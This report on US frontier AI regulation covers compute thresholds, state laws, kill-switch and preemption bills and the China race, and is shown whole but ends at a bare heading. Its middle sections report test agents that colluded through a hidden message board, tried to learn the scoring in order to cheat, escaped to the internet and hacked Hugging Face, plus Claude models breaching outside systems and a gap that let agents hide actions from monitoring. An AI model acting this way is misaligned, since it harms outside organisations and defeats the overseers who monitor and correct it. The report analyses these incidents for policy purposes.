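# Regulating frontier AI in the United States and the race with China

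## What is frontier AI, and what would it mean for a government to control it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of a given time. In November 2026 the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, on its page *Our latest work*, ranked Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of its capability index. Frontier models write software and solve long, multistep problems on their own, and some have carried out cyberattacks that nobody authorised, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports. Congress has passed no comprehensive statute on frontier AI. State laws and general-purpose federal statutes apply instead, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

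"Frontier AI" has no settled definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) collects the competing ones. Some people mean any general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day. Others add that the model must be capable of severe harm to public safety, and a few dismiss the term as hype. Governments have mostly defined it by the amount of computation used to train a model. American statutes and bills usually set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

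### How a developer makes a frontier model

Building a frontier model begins with pretraining. A developer collects an enormous body of text, code and images and has the model repeatedly predict the next fragment. After each batch of predictions, software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how an input becomes an output, to make the right continuation slightly more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it makes a poor assistant.

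Later training, often called post-training, makes the model useful. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of the desired behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Staff and outside evaluators then test whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and whether its safeguards hold. The federal government takes part only if the developer agrees. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind voluntarily, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Testing also carries risks. In July 2026 an AI agent escaped an internal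 OpenAI evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The agent ran on an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

A developer can release a model in one of two ways. It can keep the weights on servers it controls and sell access, which lets it cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Or it can publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". Anyone can then download and run the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

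The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (listed by Epoch AI under its newer name, SpaceXAI). They mostly sell access to their strongest models, though Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 in 2024, and OpenAI and Google have published the weights of smaller models. In China the main developers are the technology giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that promotes careers in AI safety and favours slowing down if safety requires it, says most Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have all done so with major models.

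A developer can use distillation to copy a stronger model's abilities with access only to its answers, even if the weights are private. The developer asks the stronger model millions of questions, records the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them.

### Why the law counts operations

An operation here is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and 10^26 is the total number performed during training, not the number per second. A processor that performed 10^15 operations every second would need about 3,200 years to reach that total. Developers reach it in months by running tens of thousands of chips together.

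Legislators care about danger, but they need a test that a company can apply before the model exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote for the state's governor, lists three advantages of using training compute: accepted methods exist for measuring it, a developer can estimate it in advance, and the data centre's operator may be able to check it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calls compute a useful proxy for ability because models with more training compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability.

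The table sets estimates by Epoch AI, most of them from mid-2025, beside the 10^26 line.

| Model | Developer | Estimated training operations | Multiple of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.2 |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance | 2.5 × 10^25 | 0.25 |
| GLM-4-Plus | Zhipu | 3.6 × 10^25 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 1.5 |
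| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | about 5 × 10^26 | about 5 |

These figures are less certain than they look. Developers often disclose too little for a direct calculation, so Epoch AI estimates the total from benchmark scores. When its researchers tested that method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the newest models, sometimes only guesses are available. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests 1.3 × 10^27 for Anthropic's Mythos 5, which is thirteen times the threshold.

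A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated quickly. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model it estimated to exceed 10^26 operations. In May 2025, its median projection was that about 30 notable models would exceed that threshold by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A rule that at first covered only a few of the largest developers would therefore extend to many smaller ones unless the threshold were raised.

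The opposite failure, where a dangerous model falls below the compute threshold, is probably more serious. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, although the total including experiments was probably higher. Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take a hundredth of that in a model that makes repeated attempts. The laws that the paper examines ignore compute used to run a model. Developers also report their own training compute, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent check on those totals in any of the three jurisdictions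 whose rules it compared.

The California report suggests using compute, if at all, as a simple first filter to identify developers for closer review. The state's statute, SB 53, does something similar. As recorded in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it counts later training toward the 10^26 total and reserves the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Starting in January 2027, a state agency must also recommend each year whether to change the definition.

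### Two kinds of control

People who call for control of AI may mean that a government should have the legal power to make developers disclose, test, delay or stop. Or they may mean that people should be able to direct an AI system and switch it off. California's statute uses "control" in the second sense when it lists, among catastrophic risks, a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

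Legal authority over an AI company doesn't enable a government to stop a model if the company itself has no working means of stopping it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026 to address this problem. The bill would require large developers to build and maintain the technical means to slow, restrict or shut down their systems. If a model did something like sabotage a shutdown instruction or hide its actions from monitoring, the Department of Homeland Security could order the developer to use those means, starting with milder steps where they would be enough. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company, rather than the government, would carry out the order, and that the government could inspect afterwards.

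The legal power is meant to guarantee the technical one, but it does so only in the cases the bill covers. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill applies to systems that a company offers to outsiders, and to incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover the incident that made it urgent. Open weights are a separate problem, because an order to a developer does not affect copies that other people already run.

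### The regulator's instruments

Governments have a range of tools short of a shutdown. The list below runs roughly from the least intrusive to the most, though a large damages award can hurt a company more than any audit.

1. Disclosure. The developer publishes how it assesses and limits severe risks, and what it found for each new model. SB 53 already requires this.
2. Incident reporting. The developer tells an agency when something has gone wrong, so that officials learn of failures that would otherwise stay inside the company. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
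3. Audit. An outside body examines the developer's practices to check them against its published plans. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House, the Commerce Department would license the auditors, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill's name for them is independent verification organizations.
4. Liability. Courts make the developer pay for harm after the event, which gives it a reason to take care without telling it how. SB 53 stops short of making developers liable for what others do with their models, as the corporate law firm behind Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* points out.
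5. Pre-release testing. Government evaluators examine the model before the public can use it. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would give this job to the Energy Department, with a right to demand code, training data and weights, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes.
6. Licensing. The developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model at all. In the version that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts forward, only developers that submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems.
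7. Emergency orders. The government tells a developer to restrict or withdraw a model at once.

The last of these has already happened, without any statute written for AI. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, the laws that restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to bar foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all customers to be sure it complied. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specifics of the security concern, which the company understood to be a way around the models' safeguards. Fable 5 later returned. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* calls the order the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model.

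### Who can make the rules

Congress can pass laws that bind developers nationwide. A bill becomes law if both chambers pass it and the President signs it, or if two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Federal agencies write and enforce detailed rules, but only within the powers Congress has given them. The June order was based on export powers that Congress had granted.

A President can move faster by executive order, which directs federal agencies. But an order creates no new statutory powers, and the next President can cancel it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

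The states hold a general power to protect their residents, so they do not need federal authorization to regulate. California has used this power to regulate an industry that is largely based there.

Federal law is supreme under the Constitution, so Congress can displace state law on a subject, which lawyers call preemption. An agency can do so too, where Congress has delegated the power. Proposals for AI differ on how much state law to displace. A draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would have blocked state laws on how developers build models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn's proposal would displace state law only where it conflicts with federal law. By November Trahan, a Democrat, favoured a federal floor, which would override weaker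 state rules and leave stricter ones standing. In December 2025 Trump had issued an order to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws the Commerce Department found onerous. The order put financial pressure on states but did not preempt their laws, which stayed in force. AP reported that in early December 2026 lawmakers still had not agreed on how much state law to preempt.

### The race argument

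Much of the resistance to federal rules is based on fear of falling behind China. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts," a remark that 80,000 Hours quotes in order to dispute it. On this view, if America slowed down and China did not, an authoritarian government could end up controlling the most powerful technology yet built. That is a serious worry, and people who want regulation often share it.

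As a case against regulation, though, the argument needs four claims to be true together.

1. Regulation slows American developers. How much it slows them must depend on the instrument. Publishing a safety plan takes some staff time, whereas a licence could hold up a training run for months, so the claim needs testing rule by rule.
2. Chinese developers will not slow. That depends on Beijing's own rules and on the supply of chips. It also depends on how far Chinese models draw on American ones, since developers that rely on distillation would have less to copy if the American frontier moved more slowly.
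3. The lead is small enough to lose. A delay of three months matters a great deal to a lead of six and very little to a lead of three years, so the size of the gap means little until someone sets it beside the delay that a particular rule would cause.
4. Losing the lead is worse than the risks left unregulated. Evidence can bear on both sides of this comparison: what a rival could do with a few months' advantage, and how likely unregulated models are to cause a catastrophe at home. But it also calls for a judgment about which danger a country should rather run, and no benchmark will supply that.

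## Why regulate frontier AI, and why not?

Weighing a lost lead over China against the risks of unregulated models requires knowing what regulation is supposed to achieve. Supporters argue that a developer's mistakes can hurt people who have no dealings with the company, that outsiders cannot see the risks a developer sees, that companies break voluntary promises under competition, and that the public is entitled to a say. Opponents mostly reply that rules written now will be bad. The events of 2026 gave both sides much new evidence.

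### Losses that fall on other people

An externality is a cost that falls on someone outside a deal. When a factory dumps waste in a river, for example, the owner saves money and the pollution harms people downstream. A frontier developer is in a similar position if it can save time or money by taking less care and most of the damage from an accident would fall on others.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an accident with a model would cause $100 billion of damage, and a $20 million precaution would lower the probability of that accident by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution would prevent $100 million of expected damage, leaving society $80 million better off. But if the developer would bear only 1% of the damage, its own expected saving would be $1 million. It would lose $19 million by taking the precaution, so it would refuse if it considered only its own finances.

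Let L be the damage, Δp the reduction in its probability, c the cost of the precaution and s the share of the damage that the developer bears. Society gains when Δp × L > c, but the developer gains only when s × Δp × L > c. With the figures above, the developer rejects every precaution that costs between $1 million and $100 million, although society would gain from all of them. The developer would have to bear at least 20% of the damage before it paid for the precaution in the example.

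Existing law already raises s. People can sue a company that injures them, and state attorneys general can investigate it. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena and others asked the company to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The threat of a lawsuit works best when the damage is modest and it is obvious who caused it. In the example, a developer with $10 billion in assets could pay at most 10% of the damage, whatever a court ordered, which is half the share needed to change its decision. The largest developers are worth far more than $10 billion, but victims would still have to prove which model hurt them and, usually, that its developer was careless.

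Criminal law is also hard to apply here. Statutes against computer intrusion generally punish people who break in on purpose, and nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two bills that would create a right to sue developers over hacking by AI agents, so the bills' sponsors presumably doubt that current law is enough.

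A harder objection for supporters of regulation is that the benefits of a model spill over too. If the precaution delayed a model that would have been worth $90 million to its users, its full cost to society would be $110 million, and society should also decline the precaution. The argument also needs a value for Δp, which nobody can measure. If the true reduction were a tenth as large, the precaution would prevent only $10 million of damage, less than it costs. The externality argument therefore supports precautions that are cheap relative to the danger, but not slowing developers down in general.

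### The break-ins of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest example so far of a developer's testing harming outsiders. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each a running copy of a model with its own task, and meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. It left off many of the safeguards in customers' versions to measure what the models could do without them. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

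Agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for each other, and then a way onto the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spent six days on OpenAI's premises examining its records, and reconstructed what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test would be scored so that they could cheat. Of the 533 that were active on the message board as the attack gathered pace, more than 90% took part, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task.

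The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, Axios reports. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test did not contain the check they were trying to fool.

Part of the damage therefore fell on OpenAI itself, which gave the company a strong reason to prevent it. Yet OpenAI did not run its monitoring software on these tests, though it had used it on many training runs. The software reads a model's chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, and flags misconduct. OpenAI estimates that the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The staff may have left the software off because they trusted the sealed environment, and not because of cost. In that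 case, a rule requiring monitoring would have corrected a misjudgment rather than a bad incentive.

The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, about one in 23,500, a Claude model broke into the real systems of an outside organisation, affecting three organisations in all. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments, left a connection open. In the most serious incident, a model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company.

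The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 carried on, Mythos 5 reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation, and an unreleased research model eventually stopped. Anthropic finds it somewhat reassuring that the newest model behaved best, but admits that three incidents are not an experiment. It also considers the breaches closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the models' training to act as people intend. That conclusion suits the company, which said it was discussing an outside review with METR.

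After these first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that they did not establish an industry pattern. Since then, Meta has said that its models also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

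None of this came close to the mass casualties that frontier AI laws are mainly meant to prevent. OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot". Cotra, giving her personal view in Planned Obsolescence, wrote that it "might be the last one we get". Her forecast is about more capable models, and the July evidence cannot settle it. The evidence shows only that developers have lost control of agents in tests they believed to be sealed, and that some of the harm fell on people outside those companies.

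### What developers know and outsiders don't

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. About seven weeks earlier, in late May, an OpenAI team had noticed an agent using the improvised message board and found that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced an alert from a security tool to the message board and decided that the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity disabled an internal service. The security team rebuilt it and the tests resumed. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the response to the outage did not know about the message board.

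Economists call this kind of gap asymmetric information. Customers, insurers and investors can reward only the care they can see, so a developer gains very little from being careful if it looks the same to them as a careless one. Some of the relevant facts are almost impossible for outsiders to see. For example, OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round a task by unintended means, which may have encouraged the behaviour that followed. Disclosure and incident-reporting rules are meant to reveal such facts.

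The incidents also expose a weakness in the argument. Anthropic's earliest breach dates from April, but the company did not know about it until 24 July, so it had hidden nothing. The two victims it had managed to contact by the end of July had not known either. A duty to report what a company knows would have produced no report of the breach for three months. To help in such a case, a rule would have to make developers look for breaches or let someone else do so.

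Others may not be able to do that job. The usual doubt is about government, which pays less than the AI companies and has few employees who have ever trained a frontier model. Wijk and colleagues had more relevant experience than most agencies could hire, and they still struggled. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and 1.2 million message-board entries, and they gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had itself taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

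The terms of the investigators' access caused other difficulties. OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover and could redact non-public information from the published report, although the investigators say they have flagged every redaction that mattered to their conclusions. The agreed scope left out the company's safeguards and planned repairs. The investigators also could not run the model that did most of the damage, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not run it either.

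Some proposals would license private auditors to do the work, one reason being that a statute granting access does not create expertise. METR wants independent researchers to trace serious incidents to their causes in training, which it expects could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. There is some evidence that outsiders can find things a developer has missed. In October METR and Redwood reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times notes that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

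### Promises under competition

These problems would matter less if developers reliably restrained themselves. Anthropic made the best-known attempt at self-restraint in September 2023, when it published a Responsible Scaling Policy that set out levels of model capability and the safeguards each level would require. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. A new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without that pledge.

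Anthropic's statement cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as reasons, according to Firstpost. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive as saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". This is very direct evidence for the argument, because a company that relies on its reputation for caution made a demanding promise, then withdrew it and pointed to its rivals. Nobody outside the company could enforce the promise. Anthropic lists three further revisions of the policy by 26 May.

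A more charitable explanation is that a fixed trigger written in 2023 may have been a poor guide to the risks of 2026. The new policy allows more flexible responses. Both explanations could be true. A regulator might also have loosened the trigger, but then the company that stood to gain would not have made the decision.

OpenAI's conduct is the main evidence on the other side. After the July incident it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, kept its largest planned training run on hold and moved staff to security work. It calls the cost and the research delays significant. In September it again paused training of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. No frontier AI statute required these steps, so competition does not always keep a company from slowing down for safety.

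But both pauses came after agents had already got out, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to continue. It resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. It has also adopted a stricter rule for the most severe alerts, under which staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This commitment is specific and sensible, but OpenAI can drop it as easily as Anthropic dropped its pledge. The accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September is also voluntary.

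Many people inside the industry doubt that companies can slow down on their own. In late July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support a mechanism to "deliberately pace" development, O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulators' involvement. A federal law could solve that problem among American developers by binding them all. It would not bind their Chinese competitors, so the same problem could arise between the two countries.

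### The public's claim to a say

Hugging Face's customers had no part in OpenAI's decision to run its test. Supporters of democratic control use cases like this to argue that people who bear a risk should have some say, through their representatives, in whether a company may impose it. In an interview with Hendrix (2026) for *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Representative Trahan said that there was "still time to govern it democratically" before the future passed to private companies or foreign adversaries.

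Polls suggest that most Americans want more regulation of AI. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in early 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% thought AI had been developing "too fast", according to AP. In an exit poll at the November elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, Crowell & Moring reports.

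None of these three accounts gives the number of people questioned. The exit poll deserves the least weight because Crowell & Moring does not name the pollster and the finding combines two subjects. A voter angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills could give the same answer as a voter afraid of rogue agents. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, so the first kind of voter is not rare.

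Opponents can fairly reply that these figures show majority support for more regulation, but not for any particular rule. They don't show how much delay the public would accept, or whether it would prefer disclosure or licensing, a difference most respondents have presumably never had to think about. Still, the demand is hard to dismiss as partisan, since a narrow majority of Republicans also thought the government had done too little.

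### The case for waiting, and Amodei's answer to it

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, now wants binding rules, but his *Policy on the AI Exponential* also gives one of the more careful statements of the case against early ones. In it he explains why Anthropic was wary of detailed legislation in 2023 and 2024. He cites the point, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information they need to judge complicated trade-offs, so their rules can be both burdensome and ineffective. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that the effects of a technology are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily.

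Amodei also draws on Anthropic's experience with its scaling policy. He writes that if a company gives itself a rigid list of safety requirements, the ones that turn out to matter little are likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks will not be on the list. A company that discovers this can amend its own policy much more easily than Congress could amend a statute.

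The Collingridge dilemma is a reason not to wait as well as a reason not to rush, because by the time a technology's effects are clear, companies and their customers have built their habits around it. Amodei's solution was to regulate in stages. Developers would first disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents, and legislators would later use that information to write narrower, binding rules. Anthropic supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois on that basis. Amodei now thinks it is time for binding rules, chiefly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models pose real dangers to computer security. He believes biological risks may soon follow.

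Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they carry passengers. Developers would have to submit models above a compute threshold to a qualified third party, which would test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could hasten the others. The government could block or reverse the release of any model that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to protect their weights, test their own security and report incidents promptly. Amodei would limit the blocking power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which gave no specifics, helps explain why a developer would ask for those limits.

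Amodei's plan might not have prevented the break-ins. OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so a power to block releases would not have applied to it. The attack happened during safety testing, and the plan would require more of that testing. Anthropic's three breaches involved environments supplied by an outside evaluator, and Amodei wants to give outside evaluators a larger role. His rules on security and incident reporting might have helped. The FRONTIER Act addresses the problem more directly, because its emergency orders could restrict a company's development and internal use of a model as well as its release.

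A follower of Hayek could say that even a well-informed insider focused on the wrong stage of a model's life cycle. That is a good reason to let an agency revise the rules as accidents reveal new dangers, but a weaker reason to have no rules, because the developers overlooked the same danger while they were free to choose their own precautions.

The compute threshold in Amodei's plan would become outdated like any other, but an agency could update it faster than Congress could. That flexibility would leave smaller developers with less certainty, since they might not know from one year to the next whether the law applied to them.

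Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, thinks Anthropic's real aim is to protect its market. His Daily Wire article, *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World’s Global Superpowers*, responds to a different Anthropic document, a policy paper on competition with China, but he also attacks the testing and reporting requirements the company lobbies for. He says they would create a thicket "that only Anthropic can navigate" and shelter expensive closed models from cheaper rivals. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they govern. Leamer also thinks Anthropic has misunderstood the contest with China. He argues that most businesses need a cheap model that is good enough, so one with 80% of frontier ability at 20% of the cost would win far more customers than a slightly better model at a premium price.

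Leamer is right that fixed costs weigh more on small companies. A hypothetical compliance bill of $5 million a year is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 10% for one that earns $50 million. But California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, and the draft that Trahan wrote with Representative Obernolte used the same threshold. Under such rules, a start-up would have an advantage over Anthropic until it grew large. OpenAI, Google and Meta can also afford compliance departments, so "only Anthropic" is an exaggeration. Leamer's point about cheap models may correctly predict the market, but it does not address the concern that some models could be dangerous.

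His argument is stronger on open-weight models. He accepts that the worry about users removing the models' safeguards has merit, but says that broad restrictions would devastate American start-ups, universities and small businesses. Amodei wants companies that develop advanced models to protect their weights, which a company cannot do if it publishes them. Taken literally, this requirement would stop American developers from publishing their most advanced models while Chinese developers kept publishing theirs. Amodei may intend an exception, but he does not describe one.

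## What does American law require now, and what would the bills in Congress add?

Federal law has nothing like the certification regime Amodei proposes. As of early December 2026, a developer needed no federal permit, test or published safety plan to train and release a frontier model. The duties written specifically for frontier developers came from the states. California's SB 53 had been in force since January, and New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois had also passed a frontier safety bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. General law, including negligence and export controls, also applies.

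### What the states require

The California and New York laws are close relatives, and they differ mainly in their deadlines and penalties.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with annual revenue above $500 million | The same group |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | The same |
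| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Both laws leave the content of the safety framework largely to the company. A large developer must explain how it identifies and limits catastrophic risks, and then follow that plan. The state can seek a penalty if the company ignores its plan or lies about it. A company is therefore legally safer if it follows a weak plan than if it falls short of a strict one. The penalties are small for companies of this size, since a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of $500 million in revenue.

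The incident rules have a larger gap. SB 53, California's law, requires developers to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, but not when this happens in an evaluation designed to provoke the deception. SB 53 therefore probably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, the best-documented AI incident of 2026.

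Two other California measures address a weakness of SB 53, which requires companies to describe their precautions but does not require anyone independent to check them. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that private bodies certify AI models and that developers who obtained a certificate receive some protection against injury lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors.

### What the White House can compel

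President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without a statute. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, ordered the Justice Department to create a task force solely to challenge those laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also threatens the funding of states with "onerous" laws.

The task force cannot cancel a state's law, but it can sue the state and try to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with an existing federal statute or the Constitution. That is difficult for frontier AI because Congress has passed no comprehensive statute on it. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC and opposes the order, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, and the order does not eliminate any by itself. A lawsuit can still influence a legislature before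 a judge rules. Colorado replaced its AI Act, which was not about frontier AI, while suits by xAI and the Justice Department were pending.

The White House's other instruments are weaker. In its legislative framework of 20 March 2026, it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", but this request binds neither companies nor states. It later issued an executive order on AI security that concerns the government's early access to new models. Such an order can direct officials to seek access and arrange testing, but it cannot force a company to hand over a model unless a statute already gives the government that power.

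The accord that six technology executives signed with Trump in September is voluntary. Breaking it would not violate any AI law, although a company that publicly promises one thing and does another could in principle face a claim for deceiving its customers.

### The fight over preemption

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The moratorium would have blocked state rules without adding federal ones, so the vote is weak evidence of how senators would treat a bill that did both.

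The administration has had more success with individual states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah and former Google employee, introduced HB 286, a frontier AI bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a bill much like California's law. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties on developers that earned at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. Developers of widely used chatbots would also have needed a plan for protecting children, and whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue.

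Utah's HB 286 cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 a White House office wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate. The letter had no legal force, but a Republican legislature had reasons to listen to a Republican White House. Republican voters still backed Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator in a June primary by 69.5% to 30.5% and plans to bring the bill back.

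The industry's case against state laws is that companies operating nationwide need one set of rules. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, made this argument at a debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He warned that states could define AI products differently, and that the cost of keeping up with their laws would fall hardest on small businesses. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, and 131 became law. Its economist estimates that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. That estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

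These figures cover AI laws of every kind. Far fewer laws are written specifically for frontier models, and a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours would also meet California's 15-day deadline. The patchwork argument is therefore weaker for frontier safety than for an area like chatbots, where Schruers can point to states that require age checks while restricting the data needed to perform them. The argument would become stronger if many more states passed frontier laws with incompatible definitions or audit requirements.

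### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

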